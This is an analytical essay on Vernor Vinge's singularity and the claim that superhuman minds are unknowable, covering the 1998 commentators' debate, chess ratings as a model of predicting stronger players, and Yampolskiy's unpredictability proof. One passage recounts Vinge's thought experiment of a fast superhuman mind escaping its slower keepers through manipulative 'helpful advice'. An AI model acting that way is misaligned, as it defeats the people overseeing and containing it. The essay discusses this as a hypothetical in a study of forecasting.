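Good also came closer to the unknowability claim than Vinge's quotation of him suggests. Vinge's extract ends with the prediction that the first ultraintelligent machine will be the last invention people need make. In the extracts on organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, the passage goes on to predict that the explosion will transform society "in an unimaginable way". Good expected the first machine to consist largely of artificial neural circuits and thought that his own theory would partly explain its behaviour. But ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" On this view, people lose their understanding gradually, over generations of machines. Good was also writing about how the machines would work inside, and people can often predict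 what a device will do without knowing that, as most drivers do with a gearbox.

### The panel and the column

Vinge first used "singularity" in this sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence at Carnegie Mellon University. He told *Wired* (2012) that the other panellists included the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and the science-fiction writers Robert Sheckley and Jim Hogan. In the *Locus* interview, he recalled thinking that if people ever made a machine of human-equivalent intelligence, things would very soon be very different, and that the result would be in some sense unknowable because the creative impetus would no longer come from humans.

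That reason is too weak by itself. Investors and regulators don't supply the creative impetus for a company's drugs, yet they forecast with some success which ones will reach the market. Vinge needed to add that the creators would be smarter than the forecasters, and he made that point central to everything he later wrote on the subject.

The roboticist Hans Moravec objected to the word "singularity" at the same meeting. Vinge recalled in a 2008 interview, published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), that Moravec agreed with everything except the name. Moravec said the change would be smooth and perfectly clear to someone taking part, and that he intended to "ride that curve". In the black-hole metaphor, he took the view of a traveller crossing the horizon rather than that of a distant observer. If Moravec was right, history contains no point at which understanding fails for everyone,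 because it fails only for people who stay behind.

Vinge published the idea in January 1983, in a guest column of about 900 words in the magazine *Omni*. On his website, he called it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", he wrote, and the world would pass far beyond human understanding.

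Vinge's image is of the centre of a black hole, not the event horizon. This suits a claim about understanding, since the centre is where theory fails. "Impenetrable" fits less well, because matter that falls into a model black hole inevitably reaches the centre. "Incalculable" would have been closer to the physics, since nobody can calculate what happens there.

### The science-fiction writer's problem

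In the column, Vinge drew evidence from his own trade, writing that the singularity already troubled a number of science-fiction writers. He wrote "hard" science fiction, which tries to stay consistent with known science, and he liked stories on a grand scale. An author who wants an interstellar empire has to set it centuries ahead. But if machines will surpass people within decades, the empire's inhabitants will not be people, and the author cannot say what they want or how they talk. Vinge wrote that a story set more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

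Twenty years later, in an interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, Vinge described other solutions. Some authors keep the superhuman intelligences offstage or constrain them by force. His own novels *A Fire Upon the Deep* and *A Deepness in the Sky* divide space into Zones, which lets him restrict progress as tightly as a story requires. He had met a version of the problem as early as 1966 in "Bookworm, Run!", a story about amplifying intelligence that ends by mentioning some of the radical consequences.

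The nuclear war shows that the writers' difficulty comes from greater minds and not just from distance in time. If distance were the whole difficulty, a war would not help, since the story would still take place a century from now. A war helps because it keeps greater minds out of the story. A novelist has to invent particular people, conversations and motives that readers will believe, but a forecaster can leave these out and still say something useful about energy use or the number of ships. Vinge's colleagues had found a limit on plausible fiction, and a limit on forecasting does not follow from it.

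### The 1993 essay

Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA-sponsored symposium held in Ohio on 30 and 31 March 1993. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He described four routes to superhuman intelligence and thought that the three involving computers depended largely on better hardware. In a note to a 2013 reprint, he added that the fourth, improving the brain biologically, also depended largely on better hardware, though indirectly.

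Vinge's dates also came from the steady improvement of computer hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence was created before 2005 or after 2030. This window does not date the upheaval he expected to follow. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants had agreed with Moravec that machines would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, which means between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which could leave the hardware short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge conceded that in that case the singularity might never come.

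Vinge's essay gives very little support for the step from AGI to superintelligence. He wrote in a parenthesis that if people can create a machine equivalent to a human, "there is little doubt" that they can build more intelligent ones shortly afterwards. Good's 1965 paper cannot support this step, because it starts with a machine already far more intelligent than any person.

Vinge gave more attention to speed. Animals adapt to problems about as fast as natural selection works, because it tests each variation in the real world. People can imagine outcomes and reject bad ideas without trying them, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could simulate outcomes faster still would differ from people as radically as people differ from the lower animals. The result would be "an exponential runaway", perhaps in the blink of an eye, and a point where "our models must be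 discarded and a new reality rules".

A slightly different text appeared in the magazine *Whole Earth Review* that winter, with the phrase "our old models". The word "old" makes the claim much easier to accept, because people might still build new models, as demographers did when population departed from the 1960 curve. Without that word, the claim can mean that no model would work, and Vinge's stronger statements elsewhere fit that reading. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, preserved in an Elon University collection of early predictions, he said he used the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

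The 1993 essay does not use the terms "black hole" or "event horizon", though many readers remember its argument that way. Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future", the same complaint he made in 1983 but without the physics. He also compared the singularity to the shock wave in a compressible flow, which "moves closer as we accelerate through the critical speed". When a blunt object travels just faster than sound, a shock wave forms well ahead of it and moves closer to its nose as the object speeds up. Vinge was describing how the approach to the singularity would feel, with ideas spreading ever faster and the lead time of his own fiction shrinking from decades to about eighteen months.

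However, a shock wave is a poor image for an unknowable future. Pressure and density change so abruptly at a shock that the usual smooth-flow equations fail there, but engineers can still calculate the state of the air behind it because mass, momentum and energy are conserved across the jump. Air that meets a head-on shock at twice the speed of sound comes out at about 2.7 times the density and 4.5 times the pressure. Von Neumann worked on shocks during the war, and Ulam recalls that he was drawn to electronic computers because the equations were so hard to analyze. If the future resembled a shock, a forecaster would look for whatever stays the same across it. The comparison was dropped from the *Whole Earth Review* text.

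The event horizon came into Vinge's account later. In the 2008 interview, Orban described the "event horizon interpretation", which holds that nobody can see beyond the singularity, and Vinge replied that he was more strongly on that side than most people. He accepted the phrase without comment, although it moved the metaphor from the centre of the black hole to its boundary.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

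The 1993 essay describes two kinds of superhuman mind, and the unknowability claim is much more plausible for one than for the other. Weak superhumanity is a mind like a human one that runs faster. Vinge argued that nobody could keep such a mind locked up. He asked readers to imagine themselves confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about 32 seconds of the masters' time, and he thought that within some years of its own time the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. He also guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though at that speed three weeks would give it more than 57,000 years of thought.

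Strong superhumanity differs from human intelligence in quality. To show that speed alone doesn't produce it, Vinge imagined a dog's mind running very fast and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak form, and that thinking about the strong form would give the best guesses about life after the singularity.

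A weakly superhuman mind would be hard to keep up with, but its thoughts would be of a familiar kind. A person with a record of its thoughts and enough time could follow the reasoning. Forecasts about it might still fail because too much happened too soon. In the essay, Vinge partly allowed for this by predicting that developments people had expected in "a million years", if ever, would probably arrive in the next century. That forecast keeps some of the old expectations but gives them earlier dates. Only strong superhumanity could make the developments themselves incomprehensible.

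Vinge made predictions even about what lies beyond the singularity. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to fit the problem at hand. He thought this would undermine the idea of a separate self, and with it the ordinary understanding of good and evil, which assumes isolated minds with narrow links between them. These may be bad guesses, but since he made them, he did not believe that everything beyond the singularity is strictly unknowable.

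Vinge's main support for the gap in understanding is the comparison with animals. The rise of humankind is his only precedent for what happens after the singularity. He argues that a superhuman machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees, and that human treatment of animals suggests how such a machine might treat people. (Good had proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule" for this situation, roughly that one should treat one's inferiors as one would like one's superiors to treat oneself.) The comparison is plainly about comprehension only in the 2008 interview, where Vinge remarked that a goldfish could not understand what he and Orban were doing. The precedent is therefore better evidence that people would lose power than that they would lose the ability to predict events, since a robin has no influence over the gardener but has learned that digging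 turns up worms.

### From smarter minds to an unpredictable future

Vinge never set out his inference to unpredictability step by step. A fair reconstruction is:

1. People create minds much smarter than any human.
2. Those minds then drive events.
3. So anyone who wants to forecast events must forecast what those minds will decide.
4. To forecast what a mind will decide, a forecaster must model how it thinks.
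5. A lesser mind cannot model how a much greater one thinks.
6. So people cannot forecast events once such minds are in charge.

The first two steps are predictions about technology and power. Vinge based the first on the hardware trend, and the second on the speed of superhuman thought and on competition. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban only ensures someone else achieves it first. Competition explains why people would build such minds and rely on them, but it doesn't show that the minds would control everything that matters. The old forecasts could still hold wherever they didn't.

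The third step follows only for events that depend on those decisions. High tide at Southampton, for example, does not depend on them unless they include a decision to move the Moon. The fourth step is too strong. A client can forecast that a good tax lawyer will lower the bill without being able to follow the lawyer's reasoning, because the client knows what the lawyer is trying to do and that good tax lawyers usually succeed. Vinge could reply that nobody would know what a strongly superhuman mind was trying to do. That is a serious reply, but it concerns goals rather than intelligence, and a mind could be far smarter than its makers and still have goals that they knew.

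Vinge's black-hole image in *Omni* belongs to the fifth step. It suggests that human models of minds fail at a definite point, as the best available theory of physics fails at the centre of a black hole. But physicists derived that failure from the equations of general relativity. Nobody has derived a comparable result about how much smarter a mind must be before a human model of it fails, or which parts of the model fail first. The fifth step therefore needs its own argument. In the essay, Vinge supports it by comparison with the dog and the lower animals, which shows that some minds cannot follow some others. The comparison does not show that people, who can reason about minds in general and write down what they work out, would understand a superintelligence as little as a dog understands people.

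The comparison can also do harm by making the other steps seem unnecessary. A reader who accepts that the future is like the centre of a black hole has already accepted the conclusion without asking who would be in charge, what they would want, or which events would depend on them.

Vinge came to doubt whether "lesser mind" would remain the right description of people. He told Orban that if the transition took years, those alive at the time would probably become more intelligent along with their machines, and his claims about unintelligibility might be correct but moot. That would not help a forecaster in 1993, who had only ordinary human intelligence.

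## The 1998 debate on whether superhuman minds can be understood

In 1998 thirteen commentators examined Vinge's concept of the singularity, and many attacked his claim that people could not understand superhuman minds. Robin Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, explains that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that people rarely stayed on one point long enough to test it. Hanson, an economist, therefore invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. The thirteen who did included Hanson himself, and Vinge replied to each. Good, Minsky and Moravec were among those who did not take part. The discussion continued on the Extropians mailing list, many of whose members hoped to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, from 6 to 20 September.

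Vinge remarked that people in his earlier conversations had doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human, but that the commentators most often criticized his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

### Goldfish and general minds

Vinge had compared people trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson objected that this treats intelligence as a ladder, on which no creature can understand anything well above it. He thought the important division was between minds that can handle abstract ideas and those that cannot. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims, and much more limited systems. Goldfish fail to understand people, he argued, mainly because they cannot understand anything abstractly. People can reason abstractly and already know a good deal about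 minds, so they should be able to grasp the general nature of a greater one.

Hanson had made a related point on the mailing list in July. In *Incomprehensible Minds*, Hanson (1998) argued that if people really were like ants beside a superintelligence, that would suggest a terrible failing of the sciences of mind, such as AI and neuroscience. In his commentary on Vinge, he allowed that the most competitive new minds might require concepts nobody had yet developed, but he saw little reason to think that people could not develop those concepts or have them explained. He also pointed out that groups already manage systems too complex for any one member, so humanity is not bound by the limits of an individual brain.

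Damien Sullivan, another commentator, based his argument on computability. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any step-by-step procedure, given enough time and memory. People can do the same with pencil and paper, so Sullivan thought a superintelligence would differ from them roughly as a computer with 16 megabytes of memory differs from one with 4 kilobytes. A difference in kind would be like that between a computer and a wristwatch, and he had seen no evidence of such a difference between humans and anything more intelligent. He conceded that some ideas might be too big for human memory, and that beings who thought a thousand times faster might overwhelm everyone else.

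These concessions matter a great deal in practice. If a machine reaches a decision in 10¹⁵ steps, which might take it one second, a person checking one step per second would need about 32 million years to check them all, and might still not see why the machine decided as it did. Hanson's argument avoids this difficulty because it requires only a general understanding, which is all that many forecasts need. But it assumes that human concepts of mind are general enough to cover minds with very different origins. A later forum essay, *Are there cognitive realms?*, discusses whether radically distinct kinds of thinking exist, but leaves the question open.

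### Forecasts without full understanding

Bostrom's commentary separated three claims that Vinge seemed to combine: that progress becomes extremely fast, which Bostrom called "Verticality"; that someone creates superintelligence; and that nobody can predict what follows, which he called "Unpredictability". Bostrom noted that if the first two came true but the third did not, people could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge was mistaken about its nature. He called the choice purely verbal, but worth settling so that people didn't talk past each other. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, later defined the event as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one, and left unpredictability out of the definition.

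Bostrom considered Unpredictability a very strong claim because it means that people cannot know what the world will be like after the singularity, not merely that they know little about it now. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they could not tell which present actions would help.

Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would start to colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, forecasters could use economic theory to predict some of their behaviour. He also thought that the builders of a superintelligence could influence its values, and that its technology would let it reshape the world to fit those values. Forecasters could therefore begin by asking who was likely to build it and what they cared about. Their forecasts would still have gaps. For example,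 someone who knew that a superintelligence wanted to maximise pleasure might not be able to calculate what arrangement of matter would do so, or imagine what it would be like to live in the result.

This argument depends on the builders succeeding in giving the machine the values they intend. Bostrom wrote that a failure would require a serious mistake, but he didn't estimate how likely such a mistake was. If it is likely, a forecaster learns much less from knowing the builders' values. In July, Dan Clemmensen (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, had raised a similar objection to a paper in which Hanson made predictions about life after the singularity. He found the paper well reasoned but said it started from unsupported assumptions about the structure and motives of a superintelligence.

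The physicist Michael Nielsen looked for predictions that do not depend on motives. He took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and pointed out that a useful prediction need not be certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified a very high probability. People could similarly rule out at least some futures. Relativity makes faster-than-light communication very unlikely, however clever the engineer. In 1982 two groups of researchers proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. So people can keep discovering what a superintelligence could not do, even without new physics.

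Vinge accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that would remain unattainable. But such limits leave open most of what people would want to know. Nielsen himself was unsure whether anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, which are already hard to forecast.

Hal Finney, a programmer on the mailing list, took the comparison with animals seriously but drew a different conclusion from it. He first posted his argument in July and reposted it on 7 September. An insect probably understands nothing in the human sense, so its failure to understand people shows little. It does have a simple model of the world built into its instincts, and Finney thought the fair test was whether that model works as well on people as on other things. He thought it did, since butterflies avoid large animals, including people with nets, and fleas and cockroaches have long thrived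 in human company. By analogy, people might correctly draw some simple conclusions about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

The analogy is good evidence that prediction doesn't require understanding, but a simple model can still miss dangers. A butterfly that avoids large animals has no defence against a farmer who ploughs up its meadow. Natural selection also had many generations to adapt insects' instincts to large animals, whereas people have no experience of superintelligence.

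Hanson also objected on practical grounds. He wrote that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many intelligent people, and that Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried to analyse the world beyond the singularity. He asked Vinge to rebuke the fans. By contrast, Eugene Leitl (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, thought it dangerous to assume that forecasts could be useful across decades of dramatic growth, because they create the illusion that one can plan sensibly. Vinge did not rebuke anyone, but he replied that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that if the transition was slow, such speculation would be "a matter of life and death". He preferred to compare several scenarios and watch for signs of each, which partly meets Leitl's concern because it doesn't require confidence in any one forecast.

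### How fast the rules would change

Max More, a philosopher and a leading figure among the Extropians, focused on speed and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He was sure that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he doubted that superintelligence would follow almost automatically and that all the old rules would then cease to apply within hours, days or weeks. He observed that human scientists already have human-level intelligence and haven't made themselves much smarter. A machine that thought faster would still have to wait for the results of experiments, and even a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. He also pointed out that firms had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved.

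If More was right about the pace of change, forecasters could compare each year's predictions with what happened and correct their models, whether or not they could understand a superintelligence. Vinge's wall across the future depends partly on change being too fast for such corrections.

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called More's doubt about the jump to superintelligence the best objection anyone had raised. He answered that people cannot rewrite their own brains, whereas a program with human-level skill could rewrite its own code and would combine that skill with a computer's speed. He thought progress would stall somewhere below the human level and then shoot past it. But he wrote several times that More could be right, and described how each gain in intelligence might improve efficiency too little to produce the next gain, so that self-improvement would stop, quite possibly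 at the human level.

Vinge defended his expectation of rapid progress with an analogy from his 1993 essay, that computers would outpace human thought as human thought outpaces natural selection. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up with the processors that drive it. He countered that progress had accelerated enormously over the previous hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, and that computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of economic growth. Finney replied that computers might have to pass a threshold before they sped up growth, since the world's computers together could still do far less than its brains. That is possible, but if so, the slow growth of the past is little evidence either way.

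Vinge said that a slow transition would be much safer and that he hoped for one. He also described how the singularity might fail to happen, in a scenario he jokingly called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Software effectiveness would rise only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each equal step forward would need hardware that is, say, ten times as powerful. Engineers who tried to build very complex systems would keep failing. A move from conventional software engineering to less deterministic, biological methods would be the sign that this was not happening. Neural networks, which engineers train instead of writing line by line, fit that description fairly well.

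### What Vinge conceded

Vinge gave his plainest account of the metaphor in reply to the commentators. He wrote that he had taken "singularity" from general relativity, which had no doubt taken it from mathematics, as a term for a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description is needed. He denied that anything would become infinite and thought the word's greatest weakness was that it suggested otherwise. He liked Peter McCluskey's proposed alternative, "the transcendence", but worried about its religious associations.

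Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, argued that a "resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular. For example, the growth equation dx/dt = x² has a finite-time singularity, but if the term −x³/100 is added to the right-hand side, a quantity that starts at 1 climbs steeply and then levels off at 100. Benford was thinking of obstacles such as breakdowns and power failures. Vinge agreed that growth would not become infinite, but he suspected that some supposedly immovable barriers would turn out to be misconceptions.

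On this account, prediction fails because a model fails, not because an event horizon hides the future. Later summaries often omit this distinction. ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* describes Vinge as comparing the future to "the singularity at the edge of a black hole", which puts the singularity where the event horizon should be. Vinge's account also supports a weaker claim than his word "unknowable" suggests. If a more complicated description is necessary, one presumably exists. People still disagree about whether humans could find it, or could use it if somebody else did, and general relativity has no bearing on that.

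Vinge now distinguished two versions of the unknowability claim. The mild version, which he still considered very credible, is that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The strong version is that people could not understand superhumans at all. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a mind at the human level can understand higher ones in a general way. He offered only intuitions, such as that higher technologies might allow styles of cognition radically different from ours. He warned that several of his intuitions rested on assumptions about what superhumans would be like, particularly analogies with distributed computer systems.

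Vinge appended to his replies an essay he had written for a 1996 British science-fiction convention, which gives an example of how different such a world might be. In it he imagined a network of billions of reasoning systems that behaved like both bacteria and business corporations. Bacteria of very different types exchange genes, so the boundaries between their species are faint and the losers in a competition still contribute to later solutions. Corporations also keep much of what their defeated rivals knew, and they can grow, merge and split. In Vinge's network, large minds would form to work on a hard problem and then break up into smaller ones, some perhaps no bigger than a human mind.

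This is a better argument for the strong claim than the goldfish analogy. People usually predict what a mind will do by asking what it wants, which assumes that the same mind will still exist tomorrow. In Vinge's network, it might not. But microbiologists can predict that bacteria will evolve resistance to an antibiotic, and economists can predict some of what happens when firms merge, without identifying a lasting self. Vinge wrote that the post-human world was in a sense beyond human knowing, and in the next sentence that the past contains hints of it.

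Vinge also described a superhuman that would be fairly easy to imagine. Its self-aware part might be no deeper than a human mind, but a vast amount of unconscious processing would give it extraordinarily good intuition. He said he had found this more level-headed picture increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years, though his intuition still favoured the strong claim.

By 7 September Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", but he still found the timing radical. He thought most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might become very hard to imagine over a billion years, whereas Vinge expected something similar within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Nine days later Vinge sent the list a two-point summary: superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and the progress it brings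 would be qualitatively less understandable. Hanson gave up, because he had hoped for a concept specific enough to criticise and Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

Hanson was a little harsh, because the second point does say something about understanding, though only in comparison with the past. Forecasts could be worse than they were and still be useful, just as a weather forecast for next week is less reliable than one for tomorrow but better than a guess. This mild claim is therefore no reason to stop forecasting, though Hanson complained that people were using "unknowable" to justify stopping. A speaker can easily defend the mild claim when challenged and return to the strong one afterwards.

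Hanson had also tried to keep the term's meaning from shifting by limiting the discussion to Vinge's concept, to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". Yudkowsky answered that he was asking about *Earth's* singularity, because they could discuss facts about the Earth but not facts about Vinge's mind. That was reasonable if the aim was to find out what would happen, but it let each participant use the term for a different event. Seven years later, Sullivan (2005) complained in a newsgroup post, *Which Singularity Don't You Want?*, that the term had become slippery, with many possible meanings.

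### A horizon that recedes

Anders Sandberg, another of the thirteen, had already tried to sort out the meanings of "singularity" by distinguishing three varieties, which the writer Damien Broderick described in his own commentary. The Transcension is a change in which people become something completely different and unknowable by augmenting themselves or moving their minds into computers. The Inflexion Point is where progress, following an S-shaped curve, stops accelerating and begins to slow. The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which people can't predict or understand much of what is going on.

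The three varieties pose very different problems for a forecaster. Progress is fastest at the Inflexion Point, but a forecaster who knows the curve can calculate what comes next. The Wall depends on what people know, so better theories might move it. Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous of the three ideas because people used it to end discussion, much as believers might appeal to the will of God. Vinge said the Wall was part of what he had wanted to convey.

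If the limit depends on what an observer knows, it should move when the observer learns more. Alexander Chislenko, another commentator, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer and has an "ever-elusive position". Michael Lorrey (1998) argued on the mailing list, in *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds*, that people's intelligence would grow as they approached the singularity, letting them see further ahead. They would always regard themselves as ordinary humans, with the incomprehensible part still in the future, so nobody would ever reach the singularity. He added that, to some people alive in 1998, the internet's users were already beyond it.

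The horizon in Lorrey's objection is like a sailor's, which moves with the ship, but a black hole's event horizon is the same boundary for everyone who stays outside, and a traveller can cross it. The objection also applies only to those who travel. Sullivan's extreme example of someone who stays put was a chimpanzee watching early humans drive its species to extinction. Another member of the list, den Otter, replied to Lorrey that the gap between internet users and less technological peoples is a gap in knowledge within one species, whereas superintelligences would be "like a completely alien life form".

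Vinge answered on 19 September. He agreed that a person who became greater than human would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon, and that "horizon" usefully implied continued change. He kept "singularity" because he thought the change would very likely be comparable to the difference between a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, and a human, and because "horizon" sounded to him like past technological changes, to which human minds had been flexible enough to adapt. His argument assumes the point Hanson disputed, since Hanson had argued that people, unlike goldfish, already have the kind of mind that can understand others.

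Vinge's second reason was that a horizon implies a traveller who stays the same person. He compared the change to a fertilised egg growing into a child, which seems too large a change to call an enhancement of the embryo. He also returned to distributed computing, and said that if its constantly changing processes became as powerful as human minds, he would find it hard to see the result as "us" moving along to better things.

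This is a strong reply to Lorrey, because his horizon recedes only if somebody survives to see it recede. It gives less support to the claim that superhuman minds cannot be understood. A fertilised egg cannot predict anything, and there may be no useful sense in which it becomes the child, but a midwife can say with some confidence what the child will look like in nine months.

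## Chess as a test: predicting a player stronger than yourself

Vinge's argument for unpredictability assumes that people must be able to model a greater mind to forecast what will happen once it is in charge. Chess is a good test of this assumption because it has players of very unequal strength, a known goal and a large record of results. A club player facing a grandmaster usually can't predict the grandmaster's next move, but can predict that the grandmaster will probably win.

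### What a rating predicts

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised the system that chess federations use to rate players. A player's rating rises or falls with each result against another rated player. If one player has a rating D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score in a game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings each expect 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The formula doesn't say how many games will be draws. An expected score of 0.91 could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in a hundred games, or 82 wins and 18 draws.

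The forecast is even more reliable for a match than for a single game. If there are no draws and the games are independent, a player rated 400 points lower will win about one in 5,700 eleven-game matches.

Moves are much harder to predict than the result. Some are easy, such as recapturing a queen, and a decent player might guess half of a grandmaster's moves. But at that rate, the chance of guessing forty in a row is about one in a trillion. The same person can therefore be 91% sure of the result and still have almost no chance of predicting every move.

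The formula has limits that matter for any comparison with superintelligence. It needs a record of games between the players or against common opponents, and a new kind of mind would have no such record. It also assumes an ordinary starting position. The engine Stockfish is far stronger than any human, but it cannot reliably beat a competent amateur if it starts without its queen. Developers have since built an engine for such games, LeelaQueenOdds, which does much better. Anyone who had used Stockfish's results to predict how well a superhuman player could do without a queen would have overestimated the human's chances.

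A single Elo rating leaves out differences in style, which can decide a game between players with similar ratings but won't help against somebody 800 points stronger. In the chess parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a player called Mr. Humman argues that nobody at the top is strictly better than anybody else, because some players are better at forks and others at pawn structure. Apriiori's *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (2025) quotes the reply from another character, Tessa. She accepts that there are many small differences in skill, but says that they mostly favour the player with the higher rating in the positions that the two are likely to reach.

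### Why surprising moves can be reassuring

Yudkowsky used chess to ask what a person expects when they believe somebody else is more intelligent. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagines the former world champion Garry Kasparov playing Mr. G, a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their moves apart, so for either player he would guess the move that looks best to him. He still expects the game to end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov. That belief has content because a draw or a loss for Kasparov would count against it.

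His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he confidently predicts that they will reach the airport. For that he must believe that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the roads. He doesn't need to know the route, or even where in the city they started.

Some readers thought this unremarkable. One pointed out that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable end, although gravity is not intelligent. Another replied that someone who knew the odds of each bounce could work out where the ball would finish without mentioning a goal, whereas knowing the odds of each of Kasparov's moves would not be enough to work out how the game would end. A third reader gave a better comparison, a thermostat set to 20°C. Its owner can predict the room's temperature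 without predicting when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and the number of guests. So this way of forecasting works for anything that reliably corrects its course toward a known target and is powerful enough to overcome whatever gets in the way, not just for great minds.

The odds a spectator gives each move do not capture a strong player's skill, because the player's choices depend on facts the spectator cannot see. Yudkowsky introduced this idea in *Expected Creative Surprises*, published a day before the essay on Kasparov, which contrasted the unpredictability of intelligence with that of random noise. His later entry, *Vingean uncertainty*, explains it with Deep Blue. Before each of the program's moves, a spectator assigns a probability to every legal move. An imaginary program called RandomBlue then chooses its moves at random, using those probabilities. The spectator's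 forecast for every turn is the same for both programs, yet the spectator should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

A simplified game shows how this is possible. Suppose there are ten turns, each with one sound move and one that loses immediately, and the spectator can't tell which is which. The spectator therefore gives each move a probability of 50%. Deep Blue can tell the moves apart, so it survives all ten turns. RandomBlue in effect tosses a coin each turn, so it survives all ten in one game out of 1,024 on average. The spectator's probabilities were reasonable for both programs, but they didn't reflect that Deep Blue chooses a move because it is sound.

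When Deep Blue makes an unexpected move, the spectator should become more confident that it will win, because it has probably found a better move than the spectator would have chosen. An unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The exception is a game as simple as noughts and crosses, where the spectator already knows the best play.

Yudkowsky named this state of mind Vingean uncertainty: as an agent gets smarter, a person becomes less sure of its exact actions and more sure of their outcome. The name refers to Vinge's attempt to write a story about a superhuman, which the editor John Campbell rejected with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Yudkowsky agreed that a smarter agent's particular actions are hard to predict, but he explicitly rejected the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than theirs.

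### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) offered a proof that people cannot accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. A person who could predict them could also make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

Anyone who could always name Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on a reference site Yudkowsky wrote for, applies this idea to an agent that designs its own successor. The designer must approve the successor without knowing exactly what it will do.

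The proof implies only that a person predicting a smarter system's decisions must get at least one wrong. A weaker player can still predict nearly all of a stronger player's moves. An amateur might, for example, predict 39 of Deep Blue's 40 moves in a game but lose by blundering where the fortieth was needed. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", even when the system's ultimate goals are known, and he says that better-than-random forecasts remain possible. The title of the journal version, listed in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), also limits the claim to predicting "All Actions of a Smarter Agent".

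The step from predicting decisions to being equally smart is also doubtful. A reader of the Arbital entry asked whether somebody could find Deep Blue's exact move by working through its calculations on paper. In principle they could, and they might understand chess no better afterward. Yampolskiy could reasonably answer that speed is part of intelligence, but then the proof is about predicting decisions soon enough for the prediction to be useful. A second computer could do even that by running a copy of the program, provided the program always gives the same output for the same input. This would be an odd way to study a dangerous superintelligence, however, because whoever ran the copy would have to contain it too.

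Yampolskiy also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. This doesn't hold in general, since a beginner's blunders can surprise a grandmaster. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2015, describes an AI that is less competent than people overall but searches among options that people find hard to handle, so its strategies could also be unpredictable. Unpredictable behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a system is smarter than its observers.

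Yampolskiy supports his case with results from computer science, including Rice's theorem, under which no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. Programmers can still prove such things about a particular program, and sometimes do. Yampolskiy also cites a result that points the other way, from Israeli and Goldenfeld's study of cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some automata, the only known way to find the state of every cell is to run the whole process. The two physicists found that they could still predict the large-scale pattern of some of these by ignoring the small details.

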